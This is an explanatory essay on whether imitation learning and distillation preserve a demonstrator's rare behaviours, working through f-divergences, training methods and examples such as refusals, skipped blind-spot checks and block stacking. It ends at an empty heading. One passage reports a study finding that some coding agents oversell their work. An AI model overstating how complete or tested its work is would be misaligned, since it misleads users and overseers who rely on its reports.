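# Whether imitation learning should preserve a demonstrator's rare behaviours, good and bad

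## What it means to imitate a demonstrator, and two ways a behaviour can be rare

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a skill by copying another agent that already has it. Engineers use it to train robots on recorded human movements, cars on human driving, and small language models on the output of larger ones. Swamy (2021) points out in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* that engineers who use it don't have to carefully tune a reward function, the score that reinforcement learning maximises. This makes it attractive for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to grade.

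An agent being imitated does some things only occasionally. For example, a large language model whose replies are used to train a smaller one might refuse every dangerous request, such as one for instructions for making chlorine gas, when only about one request in a thousand is dangerous. A driver whose recorded trips are used to train a self-driving car might usually check the blind spot before changing lanes but skip the check about one time in a hundred. Most people would want the small model to keep the refusals and the car to always check, but nothing in the training data marks the refusals as prudent or the skipped checks as careless. So for any rare behaviour, we need to find out both how training affects it and how training should affect it.

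### The basic terms

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as learning a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, human or otherwise. Most papers call the copied agent the *expert*, but *demonstrator* is more neutral, since a driver who skips checks is not expert in every respect. The learning agent is the *imitator*. When both are language models, researchers usually call them *teacher* and *student*, and call the training *distillation*.

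A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here p is the demonstrator's policy and q is the imitator's. The driver's p gives "skip the check" a probability of 0.01 at a lane change, and the question is what probability q gives it after training. For a language model, the situation is the request plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one), though for many purposes a whole reply can count as one action. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run, such as a car trip or a conversation.

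A *divergence* is a number measuring how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, treat imitation as the search for a policy whose trajectories have the smallest possible divergence from the demonstrator's. Divergences differ in how heavily they penalise an imitator for dropping one of the demonstrator's actions or for adding a new one. A *mode* is one of several distinct ways the demonstrator acts in the same situation. In Ke and colleagues' example, a racing driver sometimes steers left of an obstacle and sometimes right. If the driver goes left 99 times in 100, going right is still a mode, but a rare one.

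*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest method of imitation. In Swamy's description, an expert drives laps of a track while instruments record camera images, steering angle and pedal pressure. A standard supervised-learning algorithm then learns to predict the driver's actions from the images. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other machines, describes training a probabilistic policy by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which means adjusting q to make those actions as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence (forward KL).

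Imitators differ in how much of p they get to see. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a car at a crossroads. A recording of an expert contains only the turn the expert took, which they call a hard label. A teacher network can also supply a soft label, such as 80% for a right turn and 20% for a left. Students often have to learn without soft labels. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many companies that sell access to closed models do not expose the probabilities. If the demonstrator takes an action 1% of the time, a soft label shows that 1% on the first visit, while 50 recorded visits have about a 60% chance of not containing the action at all.

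### Rare situations and rare choices

How often a behaviour appears in the data is how often its situation arises multiplied by how probable the action is in that situation. Dangerous requests make up 0.001 of the teacher's traffic and it refuses all of them, so refusals make up 0.001 × 1 of its replies. These refusals occur in a *rare situation*, one that seldom arises but in which the demonstrator may act the same way every time. The skipped check is a *rare choice*, an action the demonstrator takes only occasionally in a common situation. A teacher that refused one harmless request in a thousand, for no discernible reason, would leave as many refusals in its logs, but they would be rare choices.

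*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour. One of its measures is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, which identifies behaviour that a model produces routinely but only for a few queries. Another is the chance that at least one output in a large batch shows the behaviour, which can be high even when the probability is low for every query.

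Rare situations and rare choices need different remedies. A student trained on 500 requests drawn at random from the teacher's traffic has about a 61% chance of never seeing a dangerous one. If it sees none, a better divergence would not help much. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) describes behaviour cloning as comparing the action probabilities of demonstrator and imitator in the situations the demonstrator visited, and in this case the data contain no dangerous requests on which to compare them. The student's response to a dangerous request would then depend on how it generalised from other requests.

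It helps to include rare situations in the training data. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *WOD-E2E* for Waymo, the robotaxi company. From one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, their automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles of unusual events, such as animals or furniture in the road. Human reviewers discarded about 70% of those miles, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original distance. Waymo's published dataset holds 4,021 short driving segments, about half of them for training, all chosen for this kind of rarity.

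Adding examples of a rare situation does not change the right action in it. If a student is trained on a hundred times as many dangerous requests, each one is still paired with a refusal, and this does no harm as long as the student can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Adding copies of a rare choice in a common situation, however, would distort how often the student makes that choice. Suppose a recording holds 100 lane changes, with a check in 99 of them and a skipped check in one. If the skip appeared ten times in the training data instead of once, the imitator would learn to skip 10 times in 109, or about 9% of the time. The right probability is 1% if the aim is a faithful copy, or some other figure if somebody has decided that the demonstrator's own rate is wrong.

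The distinction is less clear than these cases suggest because it depends on what the imitator can observe. Suppose the driver always skips the check when late for work and never otherwise. Someone who knows the driver's timetable would see a fixed response to a rare situation, but a car that sees only the road has to treat the skipped check as a 1% chance at every lane change. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that human demonstrators often take in more than the robots that learn from them. Some of what looks like chance in a recording is therefore probably a response to something the sensors missed. A researcher can at least submit the same request to a language model many times and count how often a behaviour appears, but cannot put a human driver back into an identical lane change.

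A behaviour can also be rare in both ways, when the situation seldom arises and the demonstrator seldom responds to it that way. Jones and colleagues found that a model that refuses a query on most attempts can sometimes give useful instructions if the query is repeated. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and the demonstrator gave in to 1% of those, one reply in 100,000 would be a lapse.

### Good and bad behaviours of both kinds

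Neither kind of rarity is evidence for or against keeping a behaviour. The clearest case for keeping a demonstrator's response to a rare situation comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.05% of messages to the chatbot, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A careful reply to that one message may matter more than the replies to the other 1,999. (OpenAI warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.) But a demonstrator can also respond badly to a rare situation every time, for instance if an odd phrasing of a dangerous request always gets past its refusals.

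Drivers meet stop signs constantly but rarely make the good, lawful choice to stop. Kothari (2023) reported in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* that Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software, said during a 2023 test drive that only 0.5% of people actually stop at them, according to the company's data. A system that faithfully copied the drivers in that data would nearly always have rolled through. According to Elon Musk, Tesla trained its system specially to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

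One rare bad behaviour is overselling by AI agents that write software. An agent oversells when its account of its work would leave a reasonable user thinking the work more complete or better tested than it was. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, covers 4,788 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of developers' work with such agents. Transluce had a language model judge each session and found severe overselling in 1.8% of them. In Transluce's own sessions the figure was 0.1%. A rate per session doesn't show whether the agents oversell with a small probability in any session or nearly always in the few sessions where the tests keep failing.

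Theorists often model a rare choice as an error. Sriraman and colleagues study a "noisy expert", which at each step follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and a corrupting one with probability η. They judge the imitator against the good policy alone, although it learns only from the mixture. The model describes the driver who skips checks quite well if η is 0.01. It could describe the stop signs only if η were 0.995, which would count nearly everything the demonstrators do as noise. Someone has to specify which part of the mixture is good before the model can be applied, and people disagree about whether faithful copying is desirable at all.

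### Why one occasional act can matter

A probability of one in a thousand sounds negligible, and for a single step it is. Agents take many steps, though. If an agent takes a shortcut with probability 0.001 at each step, it avoids the shortcut at any given step with probability 0.999, and avoids it at all of 1,000 steps with probability 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one shortcut is therefore

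1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The calculation assumes that each step is an independent draw. If the lapses come in clusters, say when a human demonstrator is tired, the average is still one per 1,000 steps, but more runs contain no lapses.

*SWE-chat* contains 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls (occasions on which the agent runs a command, edits a file or does something similar), or about 59 calls per session. An agent with a 0.001 chance of taking a shortcut at each call would take at least one in about 6% of sessions of that length, and about 355 across the whole collection. Modest reductions in this rate do not make the agent much safer. Halving it to 0.0005 still leaves a 39% chance of at least one shortcut in 1,000 steps, and getting that chance below 1% takes a rate of about one in 100,000.

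The same arithmetic applies to good habits. An agent that stops to question its own plan at one step in a thousand will do so at least once in 63% of 1,000-step jobs. A test of a few dozen steps would probably not reveal that an imitator had lost the habit.

### Four things that can happen to a rare behaviour

After training, an imitator may keep a rare behaviour at the demonstrator's rate, lose it, do it more often, or replace it with something the demonstrator never did. The table applies these outcomes to the two opening cases.

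| Outcome | Imitator's probability q against demonstrator's p | Teacher that refuses every dangerous request | Driver who skips 1% of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | q about equal to p | Student refuses every dangerous request | Car skips about 1% of checks |
| Lost | q at or near zero | Student answers dangerous requests | Car always checks |
| Amplified | q well above p | Student refuses harmless requests too | Car skips 5% of checks |
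| Replaced | q above zero for an action where p is zero | Student announces a refusal, then gives the instructions | Car starts to change lanes and stays astride the line |

Real cases will often fall between these outcomes, as when a behaviour survives at half its rate, and the outcomes can also overlap. If the car stops skipping the check, it can do the full check instead, which is what the driver usually did. The teacher always refused dangerous requests, so a student that loses the refusal must respond to them in a way the teacher never did. Amplification also differs between the two cases. The car can skip the check more often, whereas a refusal that is already certain for dangerous requests can only spread to other situations.

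We therefore have to compare q with p situation by situation. A student that answered every dangerous request and refused one harmless request in a thousand would match the teacher's overall refusal rate almost exactly, but it would have completely lost the teacher's behaviour of refusing dangerous requests.

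## What each divergence charges for dropping or adding an action

The divergence that training minimises sets the price of dropping one of the demonstrator's actions or adding a new one. Most of the common divergences belong to one family, the *f-divergences*. For the actions a available in one situation, the definition that Ke and colleagues use reads

D_f(p, q) = Σ q(a) · f( p(a) / q(a) ).

The ratio p(a)/q(a) is how many times as often the demonstrator takes an action as the imitator does. The function f converts that ratio into a penalty, and the sum averages the penalties over the imitator's actions. This function can be any convex function (one whose graph never bends downward) with f(1) = 0, so that an action both agents take equally often adds no penalty. If the imitator never takes an action, the ratio is undefined, so the formula uses the limit as q(a) approaches zero.

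Four choices of f give the divergences that matter here. In the table, "abs" means absolute value, and m is the average of the two policies, (p + q)/2.

| Divergence | f(u) | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | Σ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ) |
| Reverse KL | −log u | Σ q(a) log( q(a)/p(a) ) |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ [ u log u − (u + 1) log( (u + 1)/2 ) ] | ½ Σ p(a) log( p(a)/m(a) ) + ½ Σ q(a) log( q(a)/m(a) ) |
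| Total variation | ½ abs(u − 1) | ½ Σ abs( p(a) − q(a) ) |

Forward KL averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it grows large when the demonstrator does something the imitator hardly ever does. Reverse KL averages over the imitator's actions, so it grows large when the imitator does something the demonstrator hardly ever does. Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the two policies' KL divergences from their midpoint. Some papers add the two divergences instead of averaging them, which doubles every value. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any event.

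### A one per cent action, dropped and invented

The driver from the opening example skips the blind-spot check at 1% of lane changes. If the car never skips it, then p(skip) = 0.01 and q(skip) = 0, while p(check) = 0.99 and q(check) = 1. With natural logarithms, the four divergences are as follows.

- Forward KL: the skip contributes 0.01 × log(0.01/0), which is infinite.
- Reverse KL: the skip contributes nothing, because the imitator never does it. The check contributes 1 × log(1/0.99) = 0.01005.
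- Total variation: ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01.
- Jensen-Shannon: the midpoint gives the skip 0.005 and the check 0.995, so the result is ½ × [0.01 log 2 + 0.99 log(0.99/0.995)] + ½ × log(1/0.995), or about 0.0035.

The reverse-KL penalty comes entirely from the car doing the full check slightly too often. Jensen-Shannon stays finite because the midpoint gives each action at least half the probability that either policy gives it. No ratio in its formula can exceed 2, so the total can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026), which proposes a distillation method for multimodal models, gives this bound when explaining its choice of Jensen-Shannon. It reports that reverse KL produced much larger gradients early in training and that the reward soon deteriorated.

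The infinite charge sounds more protective than it is. Neural networks that output probabilities normally give every action at least a tiny one, so complete omission seldom happens. If the car skips the check at 0.01% of lane changes, forward KL is

0.01 × log(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036.

Each further tenfold cut in the skip rate adds only about 0.023 to forward KL, which is still only 0.082 at one skip in a million lane changes. If the driver chose two lanes equally often and the car chose them 30% and 70% of the time, forward KL would be 0.087. So if a network can improve only one of the two, fixing its choice of lane lowers forward KL slightly more than recovering a rare action it almost never takes.

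In the reverse case, the driver never stops halfway through a lane change, but the car ends up astride the line 1% of the time. Forward KL is log(1/0.99) = 0.01005, and reverse KL is infinite. The other two divergences are the same as before because they are symmetric in p and q. The next table adds intermediate cases, each with one rare action and one common one.

| Demonstrator's rate | Imitator's rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
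|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 (dropped) | infinite | 0.01005 | 0.0035 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.01% (nearly dropped) | 0.036 | 0.0095 | 0.0032 | 0.0099 |
| 1% | 5% (amplified) | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.0075 | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 1% (nearly invented) | 0.0095 | 0.036 | 0.0032 | 0.0099 |
| 0 | 1% (invented) | 0.01005 | infinite | 0.0035 | 0.01 |

Comparisons across columns mean little because each divergence has its own scale. Forward KL penalises a learner for placing no probability on an action the demonstrator sometimes takes, and reverse KL penalises it for placing probability on an action the demonstrator never takes. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) describes the same two penalties for language models, where a student learns from a teacher.

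Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *f-GAIL*, go a little further and describe forward KL as ignoring whatever the imitator does where the demonstrator's probability is zero. That is true of the individual term in the sum, but when the imitator adds a new action, the forward KL is still 0.01005. The imitator has to take the new action's probability from something the demonstrator does, and forward KL increases because of that shortfall.

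None of these formulas has a term for whether an action is good. If the driver's 1% habit were a second look over the shoulder instead of a skipped check, every number above would be the same. Forward KL is infinite if the learner drops either habit completely. Reverse KL is infinite if the learner adds any new action, including a safer one, such as stopping for a pedestrian when the driver in the recordings always drove past.

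People still disagree about whether it is worse to drop an action or to add one. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argued that reverse KL is ideal for producing natural-looking text or images. People usually judge such output one sample at a time, and they are bothered by samples they would not expect to find in the real world. If the only aim were to avoid such samples, the best model would produce the single most likely output every time. Huszár therefore added a reward for variety, and the combined objective is reverse KL. The argument is reasonable for image captions but weaker for rare safety habits. A reviewer who watches the car's lane changes one at a time would notice it straddling the line but would probably not notice that it never takes a second look.

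### Which training methods minimise which divergence

A recording limits which divergence engineers can use, because it contains only some of what the formulas need. Forward KL needs samples of the demonstrator's actions and the imitator's probabilities, both of which are easy to get. Reverse KL needs the demonstrator's probability for each action the imitator tries. A finite recording gives zero probability to any action it doesn't contain, so, as Huszár notes, reverse KL can't be computed usefully from the recording alone.

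*Adversarial* imitation methods get around this with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the demonstrator's situation-action pairs from the imitator's. An ideal discriminator's output can be converted into the ratio of how often the demonstrator produces a given pair to how often the imitator does. The method turns this ratio into a reward and trains the imitator on it by reinforcement learning. Two well-known examples are generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Dataset aggregation (DAgger) instead lets the imitator act, asks the demonstrator what it would have done in each situation the imitator reached, and retrains the imitator on all the answers collected so far.

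The usual mapping comes from Ke and colleagues and Ghasemipour and colleagues, who worked it out independently in 2019.

| Method | Divergence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Forward KL between actions, in situations the demonstrator visited | Training maximises Σ p log q. This differs from minus the forward KL only by Σ p log p, which the imitator can't change. |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon between situation-action pairs | The score of an ideal discriminator equals twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus log 4, and the imitator tries to lower it. |
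| DAgger | A bound on total variation between trajectories | Over T steps, total variation between trajectories is at most T times the average total variation between actions in the situations the imitator reaches. |
| AIRL | Reverse KL between situation-action pairs | The reward is the logarithm of the demonstrator's rate divided by the imitator's. Its average over the imitator's behaviour is minus the reverse KL. |

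The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) accordingly describes many adversarial methods as one framework in which only the divergence differs. Some sources, however, classify methods differently from the table. Ghasemipour and colleagues list DAgger under forward KL, because each round of retraining fits the demonstrator's answers just as behaviour cloning does, but on a wider set of situations. Their classification describes the loss that DAgger actually reduces, and it is compatible with the bound. *Learning from Observation* (2025), another survey, describes GAIL as minimising "inverse" KL and pairs it with the logarithmic reward that the table gives to AIRL.

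Researchers disagree about whether AIRL minimises reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues derived that result for an ordinary discriminator, but AIRL as first published uses one of the form e^g/(e^g + q). Its designers intended g to become a fixed reward function that could later train other agents. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, point out that if this discriminator became ideal, g would have to change whenever the imitator's policy changed, so it could not be a fixed reward. They conclude that the original AIRL does not minimise reverse KL. Their table lists it under forward KL between whole trajectories, with an asterisk. AIRL was designed to approximate that objective, but the weights in the approximation are biased until the imitator matches the demonstrator. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, still list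 AIRL under reverse KL. Whether to expect AIRL to drop rare actions rather than invent new ones therefore depends on which version is used.

The name GAIL is used for two rewards with nearly opposite effects. Ghasemipour and colleagues use it for log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. Chirra and colleagues use it for −log(1 − D). Compared with an action that both perform equally often, an action that the imitator performs a hundredth as often as the demonstrator gets a reward 0.68 higher under log D and 3.9 higher under −log(1 − D). An action that the imitator performs a hundred times as often as the demonstrator gets a reward 3.9 lower under log D and 0.68 lower under −log(1 − D). The log D reward therefore strongly discourages adding actions, while −log(1 − D) strongly encourages restoring dropped ones.

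Adversarial methods usually do much better than behaviour cloning when demonstrations are few, but it is also uncertain how much the direction of KL contributes to this. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether adversarial methods do better because reverse KL is a better objective, or because they also push the imitator towards the situations the demonstrator visits, whereas behaviour cloning only compares actions. They created FAIRL by changing AIRL's reward so that it minimised forward KL between situation-action pairs. They then compared behaviour cloning, AIRL and FAIRL on four simulated walking and running robots. With four demonstrations on the four-legged "Ant", behaviour cloning scored an average of 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607.

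FAIRL uses the same direction of KL as behaviour cloning, so the direction can't explain the gap. The authors attribute the gap to the matching of situations, and add that a proper test of direction would need demonstrators with several modes. The scores also measure average performance, so they would barely change if an imitator dropped something that its demonstrator did 1% of the time.

### Interpolated and learned divergences

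An engineer who wants to charge for both omission and invention, but not equally, can use the *generalised* Jensen-Shannon divergence. It replaces the midpoint with a mixture, m = βp + (1 − β)q, and weights the two parts to match:

JS_β = β · KL(p, m) + (1 − β) · KL(q, m),

where KL(p, m) is the average over p of log(p/m). At β = 0.5 this is the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the two mistakes cost the same. At β = 0.1, dropping the 1% action costs about 2.4 times as much as inventing one, and at β = 0.01 it costs about 4.6 times as much. Values of β above 0.5 tilt the balance the other way by the same factors.

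Huszár proposed this family to interpolate between the two directions of KL, and researchers now use it to distil language models. At β = 0 the mixture is the imitator itself, so the formula gives zero for every imitator and provides no training signal. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) avoids this by dividing by β near β = 0 and by 1 − β near β = 1. The result then approaches forward KL as β goes to 0 and reverse KL as β goes to 1. Training reported as "at β = 0" normally uses plain forward KL.

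In f-GAIL, Zhang and colleagues learned f during training. A network represents f and is designed to keep f convex, with f(1) = 0. Each round trains that network and the discriminator to find the divergence that shows the largest gap between demonstrator and imitator, then trains the imitator to reduce that gap. The learned functions differed from the standard ones and were similar for similar tasks, such as the one-legged "Hopper" and the two-legged "Walker". On Walker, imitators trained with f-GAIL earned 80% to 95% of the demonstrator's reward, compared with 30% to 70% for versions with a fixed Jensen-Shannon or reverse-KL objective.

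Doubling f doubles the divergence without breaking either condition, so the "largest" divergence is only loosely defined. The divergence f-GAIL finds must therefore depend partly on the limits of its networks and how long they train. f-GAIL also selects f by how clearly f exposes a difference between the imitator and the demonstrator. If the demonstrator skips checks and the imitator doesn't, f-GAIL treats that as a difference to remove.

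Chirra and colleagues dropped the convexity condition as well. They had a language model write and recombine reward functions as code, and trained an imitator with each. They kept the functions whose imitators behaved most like the demonstrator, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The best function outperformed the standard methods on tasks that weren't used in the search. In exchange, they gave up the theoretical guarantee that training will converge on the demonstrator's behaviour.

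### An exact copy has zero divergence

That guarantee rests on a property common to all the f-divergences above. Because f is convex, the average of f over the ratios p/q is at least f of the average ratio. When the imitator gives some probability to everything the demonstrator does, the average ratio, weighted by q, is Σ q · (p/q) = Σ p = 1. So

D_f(p, q) ≥ f(1) = 0,

and for the four divergences in the first table, the value is zero only if q equals p. (The limits used for actions that the imitator never takes lead to the same conclusion.) An imitator that could copy exactly, and had enough data and training to do so, would end up with the same policy under any of the four. It would refuse every dangerous request that the teacher refuses, and it would also skip 1% of the checks.

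Training methods don't always preserve this property of the divergences. Ghasemipour and colleagues write GAIL's full objective as the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus λ times the entropy of the imitator's policy. Entropy measures how varied the imitator's actions are, and λ sets how much the method rewards variety. In the lane-change example, with λ at only 0.01, the best achievable policy skips the check at about 1.2% of lane changes instead of 1%. The reward for variety slightly amplifies a rare choice, whether good or bad, and more data would not correct this.

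Huszár found a more serious case in *scheduled sampling*, which trains a text model to predict the real next word but randomly replaces some of the preceding words with the model's own output. In the extreme version, the best model ignores the preceding words and produces each word at its overall frequency for that position. For example, a teacher whose replies have two parts might answer a certain request 99 times in 100 and otherwise announce a refusal and then decline. A student trained this way would also announce a refusal 1% of the time, but it would then answer in 99 out of 100 of those cases. Full refusals would almost disappear, even though each part would occur at the right overall rate.

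The choice between true divergences matters only when the copy is imperfect, and how much it matters depends on how imperfect the copy is. If the car skips the check at 0.9% of lane changes instead of 1%, forward and reverse KL are almost the same, at 0.000054 and 0.000052. They differ more when the imitator cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, or has too little data or training to reach it.

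## Imitators that cannot copy the demonstrator exactly

Suppose a racing driver steers left of an obstacle on half the laps and right of it on the other half. Ke and colleagues describe an imitator whose steering has to follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, of fixed width. A bell curve has only one peak, so the imitator can't reproduce both choices, and training can only change where the peak is. Behaviour cloning puts it at the average of the recorded steering angles, which is straight ahead, so the car drives into the obstacle.

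*Misspecification* means that the policies an imitator can represent do not include the demonstrator's. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, distinguish it from errors caused by too few demonstrations or imperfect training. Neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. Their robotics examples include a self-driving car that may not recognise the hand gestures human drivers respond to at crossroads, and a humanoid robot whose body doesn't move quite like a person's. They also note that wear and manufacturing faults make even two robots of the same model behave differently. For language models, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the example of distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student. A misspecified imitator must make some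 errors, and the choice of divergence affects which ones it makes.

### A rare route and an imitator with one peak

Suppose the driver rarely takes one of the two routes. Let −1 stand for passing on the left and +1 for passing on the right, with the obstacle between −0.5 and 0.5. If training can adjust the bell curve's width as well as its position, minimising forward KL gives the curve the same average and variance as the recorded steering.

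If the driver uses both sides equally, the curve peaks at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the car hits the obstacle on 38% of laps. If the driver goes left 99 times in 100, the peak moves to −0.98 and the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.2. The car then passes safely on the left on about 99.2% of laps, hits the obstacle on the other 0.8%, and almost never passes on the right. Forward KL here turns a rare and harmless choice into an occasional crash, even though it is often described as *mode-covering*, meaning that it keeps all the demonstrator's modes.

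Reverse KL is usually described as *mode-seeking*, and in this example it makes the car pick one side. If the driver's two routes are narrow, well separated and equally consistent, a policy that copies only one of them has a reverse KL of about log(1/w), where w is the fraction of the time the driver takes that route. This is log(1/0.99), or 0.01, for always going left and log(1/0.01), or 4.6, for always going right, so the best policy goes left and drops the rare route. Training can still get stuck on the right if it starts there, because moving the policy's peak to the left means passing through steering angles that the driver never uses.

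### The case for copying one mode

Ke and colleagues compared the divergences in two problems small enough to solve exactly. They listed every policy available to the imitator, calculated how far each was from the demonstrator's and picked the closest, so the results don't depend on how well a training algorithm worked.

One problem is a *bandit*, a task with a single situation. The demonstrator takes action a or action b with equal probability and never takes action c. The imitator can always take a, always take b, or follow a mixed policy, M, which takes a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. The paper usually sets ε = 0.28, so M takes c 44% of the time. At this setting, the four divergences from the demonstrator are as follows ("always b" scores the same as "always a").

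| Imitator's policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | infinite | 0.69 | 0.216 | 0.50 |
| M | 0.58 | infinite | 0.184 | 0.44 |

Forward KL rules out "always a" because it omits b, and reverse KL rules out M because it adds c. M also scores better than "always a" under the other two divergences. If the imitator had been able to take a and b half the time each, that policy would have been the best under all four divergences, so the unwanted action comes from combining a restricted imitator with a divergence that does not rule out added actions.

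Ke and colleagues then varied ε, which they call control noise. Forward KL strongly favoured M. Reverse KL strongly favoured a single action except at high ε, where M seldom takes c and copies the demonstrator almost exactly. Jensen-Shannon fell between the two. By the formula, it favours M unless M takes c more than half the time.

The other problem is a 3×3 grid with a start, a goal and an undesirable square in the centre, which the demonstrations avoid by more than one route. Both the agent's control and its movement are noisy. Minimising reverse KL gave a policy that goes right and follows one of the demonstrated routes. Minimising forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence gave one that goes up, between the routes and into the centre. Ke and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained policies step by step instead of listing every possible policy.

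They conclude that many tasks require only one of the demonstrator's modes. If a driver has no preference between left and right, the car can always go left. If the imitator has to be wrong, they would rather it repeated one thing the demonstrator did, since people can predict the result and have already seen that it is safe. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) similarly suggests that mode-seeking is preferable for language models when the aim is to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly and discard others. But reverse KL doesn't let an engineer choose which aspects to discard.

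The argument is strongest when the modes are equally good, and in these experiments they were also equally common. A rare mode is a different case, because reverse KL would tend to drop it whether it was good or bad.

Ke and colleagues also tried reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Reverse KL scored higher on three of the robots and about the same on the other three. These tests are weak evidence about modes, though, because the demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, each with only one mode. Both methods also learned very slowly until the researchers added some of the task's true reward, with a weight of 20%, so the robots learned partly from the reward.

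### When failure is the easiest thing to copy

In the examples so far, the imitator could copy the demonstrator's most common behaviour. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a case where it can't in his Arbital post *Against mimicry*. A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of attempts, the person succeeds in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes about 10 seconds. It can fail in almost exactly the same way as the person.

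If we count a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse as three different actions, the person's probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The robot's are 0, 1 − r and r, where r is its failure rate. Under reverse KL, even an occasional slow stack costs an infinite amount because the person never stacks slowly. The only finite choice is to fail every time, which costs

1 × log(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats,

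a nat being the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural.

Forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does, since it never stacks fast. To compare its options, suppose that the robot's policy gives each action a probability of at least one in a million. Forward KL is then approximately

0.95 log(0.95/0.000001) + 0.05 log(0.05/r).

The first term is the same for every r, and the second falls as r rises, so always failing is again the best policy. The next table gives the results for all four divergences, with the floor applied only to forward KL.

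| Robot's failure rate | Forward KL, with floor | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.62 | infinite | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 13.08 | infinite | 0.658 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 12.96 | infinite | 0.609 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 12.93 | 3.00 | 0.593 | 0.95 |

A robot that always fails scores best under Jensen-Shannon divergence and both directions of KL divergence. A rare bad behaviour goes from 5% of the person's attempts to all of the robot's, because it is the only thing they both do. Total variation gives the same score whether the robot fails 5% or 100% of the time, because each slow stack that becomes a collapse removes one difference from the person's behaviour and adds another of the same size. Christiano points out that always failing also maximises the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing on a given attempt. That chance is 5%, compared with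 0.25% for a robot that fails at the person's rate.

We want the robot to produce a slow, successful stack, which the person never demonstrates. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a similar example from basketball. A humanoid robot that can't jump high enough to dunk should learn a layup instead, even if every demonstration is a dunk.

A rare good behaviour can cause the same kind of problem. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano imagines a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star, which the imitator can't learn to do. A classifier trained to tell the two apart may rely on the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. The imitator then tries to collect stars it can't get and may score very few points, even if it could otherwise match the human's score.

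### Changing how outcomes are described

The block-stacking result depends on counting fast and slow stacks as different actions. If we record only success or failure, the person succeeds with probability 0.95 and fails with probability 0.05. The robot can match these probabilities exactly by stacking slowly on 95% of attempts and failing on the rest, which makes every divergence in the table zero.

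This works only because somebody has decided that speed doesn't matter. The coarser description leaves out other differences too. A robot that glued the blocks together would be counted as successful, although the person never did this and might strongly object. The robot would also still fail 5% of the time, because failures are part of what it is copying.

A less drastic change is to specify how different the outcomes are and minimise the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move. If a slow stack is 1 unit away from a fast one and a collapse is 5 units away from either, a robot that fails 5% of the time is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units from the person, and one that always fails is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 units away. These distances are easy to choose for blocks but much harder for written answers, where changing one word can matter more than a complete rewording.

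### Maximisation and meeting halfway

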